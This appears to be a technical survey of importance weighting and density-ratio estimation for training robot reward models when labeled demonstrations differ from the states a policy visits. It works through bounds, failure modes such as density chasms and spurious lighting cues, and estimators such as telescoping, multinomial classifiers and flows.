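With 1,000 labels, the exact weights typically add up to about 60 instead of 1,000. A single label has about half of that total, and the effective sample size is about 3. Even the label with the largest weight is unusual for the policy, since about 96% of visited states have a higher ratio. A reward model trained with these weights mostly fits a few frames, including any mistakes in their labels. If the training loss includes a penalty on the model's parameters, the penalty counts about 17 times as much as intended, because the weights average 0.06 instead of 1. This pushes the model toward giving every state the same score.

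The usual error estimate can be small even when the actual error is large. In a typical sample, the estimated standard error of the average weight is about 0.03, although the average is wrong by 0.94. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found the same problem in a simulation with 100 coin flips per state, where the chance of heads was 0.5 in the labeled distribution and 0.7 in the visited one. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large. When the distributions are far apart, almost every sampled weight is close to zero, so the weights hardly vary until a rare large one appears.

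### How many labels exact weights need

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that importance weighting needs roughly e^KL samples. In the 100-feature example, that is e^12.5, or about 270,000 labels. Their theorem has two parts. Let f be the quantity to average over visited states, such as the reward model's loss, and ‖f‖ its root mean square there. With n = e^(KL + t) labels, where t ≥ 0, the average absolute error of the weighted estimate is at most

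‖f‖ · (e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P_p(log w > KL + t/2)),

where P_p is the probability over visited states. With only n = e^(KL − t) labels, the probability that the weights average at least 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_p(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Both bounds depend on how much log w varies around its mean. If it varies little, the estimate changes from useless to accurate over a narrow range of log n. In the 100-feature example, the standard deviation is 5 nats, so the transition is gradual, from roughly 1,800 to 40 million labels. At 270,000 labels, the weights typically average only about 0.4. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the two bounds don't determine whether the estimate is accurate for a range of sample sizes around e^KL, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that does.

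*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) bases the required sample size on the average squared weight instead, which gives 72 billion labels rather than 270,000, though both are far more than an expert can provide. The figures differ because of very rare, very large weights, which dominate the squared error but seldom appear in a sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that sample sizes based on the variance are often much larger than good performance requires.

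The required number grows quickly because adding a feature can increase the KL divergence but never reduce it. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each value added 0.001 nats to the divergence from the earlier ones, the total would be 12.3 nats, about the same as in the example. If the values were independent and normal, shifting the mean of each by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation would be enough.

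### What a bounded ratio rules out

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how restrictive the assumption of a bounded ratio becomes when there are many features. Its two groups are treated and untreated people in medical and social data, but the same mathematics applies to visited and labeled states.

Take equal numbers of labeled and visited states, and suppose D(s), the true probability that a state is a visited one, always lies between η and 1 − η. With η = 0.05, the ratio then stays between 1/19 and 19. This has three consequences:

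- No classifier can be more than 95% accurate.
- The KL divergence is at most (1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η), or 2.65 nats.
- If there are d uncorrelated features with variance 1, their means differ on average by at most √((1/(η(1 − η)) − 4)/d). That is 0.41 for 100 features and 0.037 for 12,288.

If the density ratio is bounded in both directions, the limits on accuracy and KL divergence stay the same however many features there are, so each additional feature must on average provide less information about which sample a state came from. This assumption is even stronger for normal distributions, because their ratio is bounded in both directions only if p and q are identical.

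The third limit is less restrictive for images because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues show that the means can differ more if most of the variance lies along a few directions. Overlap is also easier to satisfy if only a few underlying features distinguish the samples. For example, if the policy differs from the demonstrations only in where it puts the gripper, a bounded ratio for gripper positions implies a bounded ratio for whole images.

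The conflict between overlap and detailed inputs, seen earlier with the ten-frame clips, also arises in studies of treatments. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that the study has captured every relevant difference, but also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment.

Trimming, a common response to poor overlap, discards the states where D(s) is close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of states with D(s) between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. In the 100-feature example with η = 0.1, this limit is 6%, and the actual share is about 2%, so trimming would discard about 98% of the pooled data. The ratio estimates would then cover only the few visited states that resemble demonstrations, where the reward model needs the least correction.

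### When the samples do not determine the ratio

So far the weights have been exact. Estimating them adds a further difficulty when the two state distributions are separated by what Rhodes and colleagues call a density chasm, a gap so wide that even an almost perfectly accurate classifier gets the ratio wrong.

They demonstrate this with a classifier that has only one adjustable parameter. Visited states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of one millionth, labeled states follow N(0,1), and there are 10,000 samples from each. The log ratio has the form

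log w(x) = 13.8 − a · x²,

where the constant 13.8 is already correct and the true value of a is 5 × 10^11. The model is therefore correctly specified, and a grid search finds the minimum of the loss without relying on an optimizer. The estimate of a is still far from the true value.

The visited states all lie within a few millionths of zero, while the closest of the 10,000 labeled states is typically about 90 millionths away. There are no samples in between, so many values of *a* separate the two sets almost perfectly. In such a sample, the loss is lowest when *a* is about 140 times too small. At ten millionths from zero, where the policy practically never goes, the estimated ratio is then about 700,000, while the true ratio is practically zero. Every label gets a weight of roughly a millionth or less.

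In this experiment, Rhodes and colleagues found that an exponential increase in sample size reduced the estimation error only linearly. They report the same inefficiency for other common classification losses. Gutmann and colleagues illustrate the cause with two 10-dimensional normal distributions that have the same mean but different spreads. As the difference in spread grows, the logistic loss becomes flatter around its minimum. Very different ratios then fit the samples almost equally well, so random variation in the samples determines which one the classifier learns.

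Rhodes and colleagues observed that classifier-based estimates usually become unreliable when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. One of their tests used pairs of correlated variables. Each pair contributed 0.51 nats, so the divergence reached 20 nats with about 80 variables. Estimates can also fail below 20 nats when there are too few samples. The one-parameter experiment has a KL divergence of only 13.3 nats, and it fails with 10,000 samples. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion, that experiment would require about 600,000 samples even with exact weights.

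Their results on images suggest that real gaps can be far larger. They fitted a normal distribution to images of handwritten digits, then estimated the density ratio between real digits and samples from that distribution. Multiplying the fitted distribution by the correct ratio would give the distribution of real digits. Multiplying it by a single classifier's estimate raised the average log-likelihood of real digits by between 0 and 27 nats, depending on how they measured it. A method that splits the ratio into smaller steps raised it by about 360 nats, so the single classifier had missed most of the difference between the real digits and the samples.

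### Perfectly separated samples

The estimate can also fail to converge. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) explains this for two normal distributions with variance 1, where visited states have mean m and labeled states have mean −m. The true log ratio is 2m · x, so logistic regression should find a slope of 2m. But if m is large, every visited state in the sample is probably positive and every labeled one negative. Any positive slope then classifies all the samples correctly, and a steeper slope always makes the loss smaller, so the fitted slope grows without limit.

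With m = 4 and 1,000 states in each sample, there is at least a 94% chance that the two samples are perfectly separated. They can overlap only if some states fall on the wrong side of zero, and Choi and colleagues show that the number of states that must be drawn for this to happen grows exponentially in m².

In practice, stopping training or adding a penalty limits the slope, so the size of the weights depends on the number of training steps or the strength of the penalty, not on the data. For m = 4, the two labeled states closest to zero typically lie near −0.8 and −1.1. At the true slope of 8, the closer one gets about 11 times as much weight as the other. If training stops at a slope of 20, it gets about 400 times as much. All the weights are close to zero in both cases, but rescaling them to average one gives almost all the weight to a single labeled state.

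Images make separation much easier. A linear classifier can separate up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, however they are labeled, unless they fall in a special arrangement, such as three points on a line. Sensor noise makes such arrangements very unlikely. With 12,288 pixel values per frame, logistic regression can therefore perfectly separate 1,000 labeled frames from 10,000 visited ones even if both samples come from the same distribution. The correct density ratios would all be one, but the fitted ratios would reflect noise. Held-out accuracy reveals this overfitting because it stays near chance. When p and q really are far apart, held-out accuracy is also close to 100%, so it doesn't show that the slope is too steep.

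Using a neural network does not solve this problem. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows a classifier completely failing to estimate the ratio between two narrow normal distributions centered at −1 and 1. It also cites Masahiro Kato and Takeshi Teshima, who found that most ratio estimators, especially those that use deep networks, overfit when the two distributions are far apart (a "density chasm").

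Even without overfitting, a network must extrapolate the ratio wherever it has no data. In Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, a small network estimated the ratio from 1,000 draws from each of two normal distributions. When the means were eight units apart, the samples hardly overlapped, so the squared Hellinger distance should have been almost 1 (it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap). The value computed from the estimated ratio was far lower. The paper attributes the error to extrapolation, because networks of this type continue in straight lines beyond their training data.

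### Lighting, cameras and other irrelevant differences

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the labeled frames from the visited ones. If the demonstrations took place in the morning and the policy ran in the evening, the clearest difference may be the lighting. The true ratio for whole images also depends on the lighting, so this isn't an estimation error.

The drawer example shows the cost. Suppose 95% of labeled frames are in bright light and 95% of visited frames are in dim light, regardless of what the drawers are doing. The exact weights for 1,000 labels are then as follows:

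| Frame shows | Light | Labels | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested drawer open | Bright | 570 | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Requested drawer open | Dim | 30 | 3.2 | 9.5% |
| All drawers closed | Bright | 332.5 | 0.045 | 1.5% |
| All drawers closed | Dim | 17.5 | 16 | 28.5% |
| Wrong drawer open | Bright | 47.5 | 0.63 | 3% |
| Wrong drawer open | Dim | 2.5 | 228 | 57% |

On average, two or three labels carry more than half the weight. A success in dim light counts five times as much as a wrong-drawer failure in bright light, although the policy's main problem is opening the wrong drawer. The effective sample size falls from 134 to about 7.

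A classifier that uses only the lighting gives a worse result. It is 95% accurate on balanced samples, and also using the drawers would lower its logistic loss but not raise its accuracy, so a network that stops training early may never learn to use them. The lighting-only classifier gives every dim frame a weight of 19 and every bright frame a weight of 0.053. If the reward model's errors don't depend on the lighting, the weighted error rate is 5%, the same as without weights, while the true rate on visited frames is 26%. The weights also reduce the effective sample size to 55, so the developer loses most of the labels' value without correcting the estimate.

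If neither the expert's labels nor the reward model's errors depend on the lighting, the developer can base the weights on the drawers alone. The expected weighted loss stays the same and the effective sample size returns to 134. But a reward model trained mostly on bright frames may make more mistakes in the dark, in which case the ratio should include the lighting.

An irrelevant difference can also eliminate the overlap between the two distributions. If the expert's hand is visible in every demonstration but never appears when the policy runs, no labeled frame could have come from the policy. The correct weight for every label is then zero, no matter how similar the robot's behavior is.

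Researchers first studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Zolna and co-authors tried to stop the classifier from relying on what they call spurious associations. They penalized it for telling apart expert and robot frames that differed only in irrelevant ways. They could use the opening frames of each episode for this, without collecting extra data, because those frames contain little or no task behavior. The paper reports that this also made imitation more robust to changes in starting conditions, for example in a block-insertion task.

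*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how, if the classifier relies on spurious features, the policy can converge to states that have those features but don't amount to meaningful behavior. With density-ratio weighting, the policy cannot earn reward by changing the lighting unless the reward model has also learned to respond to lighting.

More recently, Xu, Wei and Ma estimated density ratios on raw images, using photographs of celebrities and faces from the image generator DDIM. For each image, a network estimated the density of real photographs relative to an equal mixture of real and generated ones, a ratio between 0 and 2. Of 160,000 generated faces, 159,719 received lower estimates than every real photograph, although they looked realistic. The network had trained on these images, so memorization may explain part of the separation.

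Xu and colleagues then used regression to relate the scores of real photographs to 40 recorded attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The attribute with the largest negative coefficient was "5 o'clock shadow", which they interpret as strong lighting that casts shadows. The phrase normally means beard stubble, so this is weak evidence about lighting. Their inspection of the images provides better evidence, since the generated faces with the lowest scores were mostly frontal portraits with simple backgrounds and bright, even lighting. In robot data, such a ratio would give more weight to labels with the right background and camera angle, whether or not these were related to the reward.

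### Why pixel distances say little

The Gaussian kernel in KLIEP and KMM depends only on the distance between two images. In high dimensions, these distances can be almost identical. Suppose each of an image's 12,288 values independently follows N(0,1) in the labeled data. The distance between two images is then about 157, with a standard deviation of about 1. Now suppose the policy shifts every value slightly, so that the KL divergence is 12.5 nats, as in the 100-feature example. The typical distance between a labeled and a visited image rises by only 0.08, so random variation between images hides the difference that the weights should correct.

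Choosing another kernel width does not solve this. If the width equals the typical distance, every pair of different images has a similarity of about 0.61, give or take 0.004. KLIEP's weight for a label is a weighted average of the label's similarities to the kernel centers, each divided by that center's average similarity to all the labels. These relative similarities are all close to one, so no label's weight can differ from one by more than about 3%. KMM is less constrained, but the true weights span many orders of magnitude, and a rough calculation for 1,000 labels gives KMM's weights a standard deviation of only about 0.4. With either method, the reward model is nearly the same as it would be without weighting.

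A narrow kernel makes the weights more uneven, but largely at random. With a width of 10, small differences in distance produce large differences in similarity, but the policy's shift explains only about 0.1% of the variation in squared distances, so the most weight goes to labeled states that happen to be closest to the kernel centers. Below a width of about 4, the similarities are so small that a computer rounds them to zero.

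Real pixels are correlated, so distances between camera frames vary more than in this calculation. But the largest distances often come from the wrong source. Brightening a whole 64-by-64 image by 5 levels out of 255 moves it exactly as far as changing an 8-by-8 patch by 40 levels:

12,288 × 5² = 192 × 40² = 307,200.

The patch could show the open drawer that determines the reward, while the brightness could depend on a passing cloud. A Gaussian kernel treats the two changes as equally large. KLIEP and KMM may then give more weight to labeled frames that match the visited ones in brightness, even if those labeled frames show the wrong behavior.

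### Warning signs that need no new labels

A developer can detect many of these failures using the labeled frames and unlabeled frames from the policy. If a check uses a classifier, the developer should compute its accuracy and weights on held-out frames.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on balanced samples | About 99% or higher | The true ratio is extreme, or the classifier has found an irrelevant difference |
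| Largest weight divided by the sum of all weights | Well above 1% | A few labels dominate training |
| Average weight over labeled frames, before rescaling | Far below one | The labels miss states that the policy often visits |
| Weights after longer training or with a weaker penalty | Log weights change by several nats | The samples do not determine the ratio |
| Accuracy on the opening frames of episodes | Clearly better than chance | The classifier uses lighting, camera position or the initial arrangement |
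| Relation of log weights to brightness, camera and recording session | Strong | The weights favor labels for reasons unrelated to the reward |
| Kernel similarities between different frames | Nearly all equal, or nearly all zero | The kernel carries little information about the policy's shift |

D'Amour and colleagues' limit on accuracy explains why high classifier accuracy is a warning sign of extreme density ratios. If a classifier is 99% accurate on balanced samples, some states must have a ratio of at least 99 or at most 1/99. Labels with very small ratios contribute little, while a few labels with very large ratios can dominate.

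The check on the largest weight comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, who suggest 1% as a possible threshold. The largest weight's share of the total is 1.2% in the original drawer example with 1,000 labels and about half in the 100-feature example. Chatterjee and Diaconis average this share over many simulated samples, but a developer with one set of labels can only approximate that average by resampling. They also expect estimates of the KL divergence to be an unreliable check, because these depend on the same rare states as the weighted average.

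The test on opening frames adapts Zolna and co-authors' method. A classifier may separate the demonstrations from the policy's runs because the recording conditions differ, or because the objects start in different places, which can matter for the reward. Comparing demonstrations from two different days helps to separate these explanations. If a classifier can also distinguish the two days, the recording conditions probably contribute to the weights.

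Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the estimate is wrong even though no weight in the sample is unusually large. Labels are drawn uniformly from N states, and the policy spends just over half its time in one of them. A sample much smaller than N will probably miss that state, so every sampled label has a weight of one half. The error can be detected here because the average weight is 0.5 when it should be close to one. If the policy spent only 5% of its time in the missed state, the average would be about 0.95, which is easy to mistake for sampling error.

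A developer can check for such gaps more directly by counting the visited frames that have a higher estimated ratio than any labeled frame. With exact ratios and 1,000 labels, these are typically about 1% of visited frames in the running example, where the policy shifts a single number by one unit, and about 96% in the 100-feature example. The developer can then look at the highest-scoring frames to see whether they contain a failure the expert never labeled or just a different camera angle.

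## Methods for estimating ratios between distant distributions

When labeled and visited states are far apart, a developer can either estimate the extreme density ratio more accurately or replace it with a milder one. Only a milder ratio increases the effective number of labels. In the 100-feature example, where the policy shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, even exact weights give 1,000 labels an effective sample size of about 3. More accurate estimates are still useful for showing how far apart the distributions are and for avoiding the extra damage from a classifier whose slope is far too steep.

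### Telescoping

Telescoping estimation, which Rhodes and colleagues introduced, builds a series of datasets that change gradually from visited states to labeled ones. If m_1, …, m_J are the distributions of these intermediate datasets, then

w(s) = (p(s) / m_1(s)) · (m_1(s) / m_2(s)) · … · (m_J(s) / q(s)),

because every intermediate density cancels. The method has three steps:

1. Pair each visited state s_p with a random labeled state s_q and mix them as √(1 − a²) · s_p + a · s_q. Raising a from 0 to 1 in stages gives the intermediate datasets. For data that can't be averaged, such as categories, replace a growing share of the visited state's entries with the labeled state's entries.
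2. Train one classifier for each pair of adjacent datasets, using the logistic loss. The classifiers share most of their network layers.
3. Multiply the estimated ratios, or add their logarithms.

In the earlier example, 1,000 visited states from N(4,1) and 1,000 labeled states from N(−4,1) are probably perfectly separated, so a single logistic regression can't recover the true log ratio, 8x. Seven intermediate datasets with means 3, 2, …, −3 split the problem into eight like the running example, each with a true slope of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Each estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.055. Even if all eight errors had the same sign, the total slope would typically be within about 0.4 of the correct value of 8.

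The weights are now accurate but hardly more useful, because the effective sample size of the 1,000 labels is still between one and two.

In a one-parameter test by Rhodes and colleagues, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. In their test with 320 correlated variables, it recovered a divergence of about 80 nats, four times the level at which single classifiers usually become unreliable. On images of handwritten digits, using anywhere from 5 to 30 intermediate datasets made little difference, but mixing raw pixels, instead of first transforming them to a standard normal distribution, worsened the result by about 0.1 bits per pixel, or 54 nats per image. Mixing is likely to be even harder for robot data, because averaging two camera frames produces a double exposure that a camera wouldn't normally record.

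### One classifier for all the datasets

Telescoping multiplies the ratios that all the classifiers estimate at the same state, but each classifier trains on only two adjacent datasets. In the example, the classifier for the datasets centered at 4 and 3 also has to score labeled states near −4. A straight line extrapolates correctly there, but a neural network may not. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments. They speculate that sharing layers among the classifiers helps.

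Srivastava and colleagues show that using intermediate distributions to estimate a density ratio can be harmful. They placed three intermediate datasets between two narrow normal distributions centered at −1 and 1, and used four classifiers, one for each adjacent pair. Each classifier was accurate on its own training distribution but inaccurate on samples from the two original distributions, and the product of their ratios was also inaccurate.

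Their alternative is a single multinomial classifier, which assigns each state to one of several classes: visited, labeled, or one of the auxiliary datasets. The network gives each class c a score h_c(s) and converts the scores to probabilities,

P(c | s) = π_c · exp(h_c(s)) / Σ_k π_k · exp(h_k(s)),

where π_c is the share of class c in the pooled data. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the loss is lowest when these equal the true class probabilities, π_c · p_c(s) / Σ_k π_k · p_k(s), where p_c is the distribution of class c. Dividing the probability of the visited class by that of the labeled class cancels the sums and leaves

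log w(s) = h_visited(s) − h_labeled(s).

All the scores are now trained on all the datasets, and the auxiliary data don't need to form a chain. In a one-dimensional problem, Srivastava and colleagues used a single broad distribution that covers both p and q.

The table shows their estimates of the KL divergence between pairs of normal distributions, in nats.

| Test | True value | Single classifier | Telescoping | Multinomial |
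|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The multinomial classifier is the most accurate in every row except the fifth, where telescoping is slightly closer. But a KL estimate averages log w over visited states, while reward-model training uses the weights of labeled states. The tests also favor the estimators, because the log ratio of two normal distributions is quadratic and the classifiers used quadratic functions, whereas no such formula is available for camera frames.

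Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test with heavier-tailed distributions that a quadratic function doesn't fit exactly, and the estimates stayed within about 10% of the true divergence. That accuracy is good for a divergence but may not be enough for weights. For a divergence of 100 nats, a 10% error is 10 nats, which in log w would change a weight by a factor of about 22,000. An error shared by every state would disappear when the weights are rescaled to average one, but the error isn't guaranteed to be the same for every state.

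Results for the same method also differ between papers. On grids of handwritten characters, Rhodes and colleagues report that the features learned by telescoping identified more than 97% of the characters. Srivastava and colleagues ran telescoping on the same task and got 91% for grids of four characters and 85% for grids of nine, compared with about 100% for their own method.

### Continuous paths and flows

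With infinitely many intermediate datasets, the sum of log ratios becomes an integral. Let p_t be a path of distributions that starts at q when t = 0 and ends at p when t = 1. Then

log w(s) = ∫₀¹ ∂_t log p_t(s) dt.

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log density at s changes along the path. In the running example, the path can be N(t,1), whose time score, x − t, integrates to the correct log ratio, x − 1/2.

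A network could learn the time score by regression if its true values were available, but the densities p_t are unknown. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, solve this by conditioning on a data point z, such as the end of the path. Given z, the intermediate states follow a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so the conditional time score has an exact formula. Differentiating p_t(s) = E_z[p_t(s | z)] and dividing by p_t(s) gives

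∂_t log p_t(s) = E[∂_t log p_t(s | z) | s].

The unknown time score is therefore the average of the known conditional scores. Squared-error regression estimates the average of its targets, so a model can learn the time score by training on the conditional scores.

The main benefit is speed, with a training step on handwritten digits taking 58 milliseconds, compared with 347 for an earlier method that has to differentiate the network with respect to time. The log-likelihood was slightly better, at 1.26 bits per pixel instead of 1.30. These figures are for a version that learns a separate score for each dimension and adds the scores up, because the basic version could not be trained on the digits in practice. Yu and colleagues caution that such log-likelihoods are valid only if the estimated density integrates to one. When they tried to compute the correction for this, its logarithm ranged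 from −1,100 to 650 depending on a step size.

Their theoretical error bound averages over the states at one end of the path. A developer who wants weights should put the labeled states at that end, by estimating q/p and inverting it. One of their experiments is more relevant to weighting because it measures the error on an equal mixture of both distributions. For normal distributions four units apart in every dimension, the new method was consistently more accurate than the earlier one after the same number of training steps.

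Computing the integral can take hundreds of passes through the network for each state. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment*, train a network to output the average time score over any interval from l to t. The average over the whole path is log w(s), so one pass is enough. In the running example the average is x − (l + t)/2, which again gives x − 1/2 for the interval from 0 to 1. The network, u, has no direct targets for these averages, but the correct ones satisfy

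u + (t − l) · du/dt = the time score at t.

Early in training the derivative is mostly noise, so training starts with short intervals, where that term is small, and gradually lengthens them.

With 160 correlated variables and a true value of 40 nats, the best version had a squared error of 0.72 after two passes, while two methods that compute the integral had errors of 1,216 and 500. But with a true value of 10 nats and ten passes, the version with gradually lengthening intervals estimated 11.1, which was further off than the other two methods' estimates of 9.5 and 10.1. The training schedule also had a large effect, as one version that trained only on single points in time estimated 74 nats when the true value was 30.

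In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) train a generative model instead of building a path between p and q. The model turns random noise into data under a chosen condition, which for reward labels would be "labeled" or "visited". Running it backward carries a state to the noise distribution, which is the same for both conditions, so the log ratio there is zero. They add up the changes in the log ratio along this trajectory, which is faster than computing two log densities and subtracting them.

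With 160 correlated variables and 100,000 samples from each distribution, the method's average error was between 0.11 and 0.16 nats, compared with 0.87 for Yu and colleagues' method. With 320 variables, two of the method's three versions were wrong by about 21 nats, while the third, which adds noise to the path, was wrong by 1.2 nats.

Antipov and colleagues also tested the method on 68,000 blood cells, which they randomly marked as treated or untreated with probabilities that differed between cell clusters. Where the differences were large, about 98% of the estimated log ratios in the affected clusters had the correct sign. A simpler nearest-neighbor method reached 99% but was worse at telling affected clusters from unaffected ones.

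The experiments on these estimators use artificial distributions, images, tabular data and gene expression, not states from a policy's runs. Robot frames would add correlated samples and changes in recording conditions. A developer may also have far fewer than 100,000 demonstration frames.

### Features that preserve the ratio

Another approach is to convert each frame to features and estimate the ratio between the two distributions of features. How this affects the weights depends on whether the conversion loses information.

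Choi and colleagues train a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network, on the labeled and visited samples together so that the combined features follow a standard normal distribution. At any state, an invertible map changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The features may make the ratio easier to estimate, but they don't change the exact weights, the KL divergence or the effective sample size.

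Srivastava and colleagues object that such a map therefore can't bring the two distributions closer in any way that matters for the ratio. It can move their centers together, but only by also compressing or reshaping the distributions. In their test with 320 variables and a true value of 80 nats, the flow-based method estimated 9, which was even lower than the estimate from a single classifier on the original variables.

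Choi and colleagues' own results are better, though uneven. They trained a handwritten-character classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images, weighting the synthetic ones by the estimated ratio. Accuracy was 76.7% without weights, 76.5% with weights estimated from pixels, and 78.4% with weights estimated from features. With kernel mean matching, features also gave the lowest error on a breast cancer dataset at nearly every penalty strength. On two other datasets, KLIEP's weights did not significantly improve on unweighted training, with or without features.

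### Features that average the ratio

Features that lose information give milder weights. Let φ(s) be the features of state s, and let p_φ and q_φ be the distributions of the features among visited and labeled states. Several states can share the feature value z, so

p_φ(z) = Σ_{s: φ(s) = z} p(s) = Σ_{s: φ(s) = z} q(s) · w(s).

Dividing by q_φ(z) gives the feature ratio:

w_φ(z) = p_φ(z) / q_φ(z) = E_q[w(s) | φ(s) = z].

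Each labeled state's weight is the true ratio averaged over all labeled states with the same features. Averaging can't increase the mean squared weight, so in large samples the effective sample size stays the same or rises. The KL divergence stays the same or falls, and when it falls the ratio is easier to estimate.

If the expert's reward in the 100-feature example depends on only four of the features, and the reward model uses only those four as input, the average squared weight falls from e^25 to e, and the effective sample size of 1,000 labels rises from about 3 to about 370. With ten features instead of four, the effective sample size would be about 80.

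These milder weights are valid for reward learning if the features keep everything on which the label and the prediction depend. The average loss L(s) is then the same for all states with the same features, so replacing their individual ratios with the average ratio does not change the expected weighted loss. In general, the error is

E_p[L(s)] − E_q[w_φ(φ(s)) · L(s)] = E_q[Cov_q(w(s), L(s) | φ(s))].

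The covariance on the right is taken over labeled states that have the same features. It is positive if, among those states, the reward model is wrong more often on the ones the policy visits more often. The features can omit information that affects the loss, as long as that information is unrelated to the ratio among states with the same features.

In the drawer example, suppose the features record whether a drawer is open but not which one. Open drawers make up 65% of labeled frames and 70% of visited ones, so the weights are nearly equal:

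| Features show | Labeled | Visited | Weight | Reward model's error rate on labeled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drawer is open | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.049 |
| All drawers are closed | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The weighted error rate is 5%, the same as without weights, but the true rate on visited frames is 26%. The estimator averages the weight of 12 for wrong-drawer frames with the weight of 0.17 for the far more common successes because the features do not distinguish them. Neither the effective sample size, which is 989 out of 1,000, nor the average weight reveals the problem.

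Dropping a feature can also cause an error when the feature has no influence on the expert. In the earlier case, where demonstrations are mostly bright and the policy's runs mostly dim, suppose the reward model's error rate on wrong-drawer frames is 38% in bright light and 78% in dim light. These rates still average 40% over the labeled frames, so weights based only on the drawers give an estimated error rate of 26%, while the true rate on visited frames is 47%.

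Training the reward model on the same features that determine the weights satisfies the condition on predictions, because the predictions then can't depend on anything the features leave out. The condition on labels is harder to satisfy. If the features come from a network trained mostly on successful demonstrations, that network may not have learned to distinguish the wrong drawer from the right one. A pretrained vision network might preserve that difference, but it might also preserve differences in lighting and camera angle, which would bring back the extreme weights.

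A developer can look for information missing from the features by training a second classifier on whole frames. Among held-out labeled frames with similar features, the reward model's loss should not rise or fall with this classifier's estimated ratio. In the drawer example, the loss would rise, because the open-drawer frames with the highest ratios are the ones that show the wrong drawer. The second classifier only needs to rank the frames correctly for this check. The check can't reveal a type of failure that the expert never labeled.

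### Data from earlier policies

Robot developers have often saved runs of earlier policies, which provide data that lie between the demonstrations and the current policy's states. These runs could serve as the intermediate datasets in telescoping or as the auxiliary classes of a multinomial classifier. They consist of real camera frames, not mixtures of unrelated ones, and if each policy changed only a little, adjacent datasets should have similar distributions. Rhodes and colleagues suspect that knowledge of a particular task could lead to better intermediate datasets, but they do not test earlier policies, so using them this way is still a proposal.

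Telescoping through successive policies could fail if the largest gap is between the human demonstrations and the first policy, with no data in between. Successive policies may also move away from the demonstrations and back again, which adds classifiers and errors without helping to bridge the demonstrations and the final policy. If each policy ran on a different day, the classifiers may learn to recognize the day. A classifier that compares two late policies must also score demonstration frames unlike anything those policies visit, a problem Srivastava and colleagues raise with telescoping in general.

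Even if the estimates were perfect, the weights would be as extreme as before. Labeling some frames from earlier policies would help more, because it changes the labeled distribution. If the demonstrations follow N(−4,1), the current policy visits N(4,1) and the previous policy visited N(3,1), then 100 labels on the previous policy's frames have an effective sample size of about 37. The 1,000 demonstration labels have an effective sample size between 1 and 2.

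## Clipping, flattening and self-normalizing the weights

Even an exact density ratio can put most of the weight on a few labels. A developer who can't collect more labels can make the weights more even, which reduces the variance of the weighted loss but usually biases it. Clipping lowers every weight above a ceiling to that ceiling. Flattening raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and the relative density ratio puts a mixture of p and q in the denominator. Self-normalization divides the weights by their sum, which changes their scale but not their proportions.

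### Squared bias plus variance

Suppose a developer estimates the reward model's loss on visited states, R = E_p[L(s)], with weights v that may differ from the true ratio w. From n independent labels with losses ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n, the estimate is R̂ = (1/n) · Σ_i v(s_i) · ℓ_i. Its error is the sum of a random deviation from its own average and a fixed gap between that average and R. On squaring the sum, the cross term averages zero, which leaves

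E[(R̂ − R)²] = (E_q[v · L] − R)² + Var_q(v · ℓ) / n.

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero for exact weights. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most E_q[v²]/n, where E_q[v²] is the average squared weight, or second moment. For exact weights, this bound is 2.72/n in the running example, where labeled states follow N(0,1) and visited states follow N(1,1), and 72 billion/n in the 100-feature example.

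In the drawer example, let the loss be 1 when the reward model misjudges a frame and 0 otherwise. The exact weights give a variance of 2.83/n, almost all of it from wrong-drawer frames. The unweighted estimate has a variance of 0.047/n, but it is too low by 0.21 on average. With fewer than about 65 labels, the unweighted estimate has the smaller mean squared error.

### A learning bound for unbounded weights

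Training compares many reward models, so the weighted loss has to be accurate for all of them at once. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a guarantee of this kind for exact weights and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2^(5/4) · √E_q[w²] · ((d · log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n)^(3/8),

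where R̂_w(f) is the weighted loss on the n labels and d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The bound requires a finite second moment but no upper limit on the ratio.

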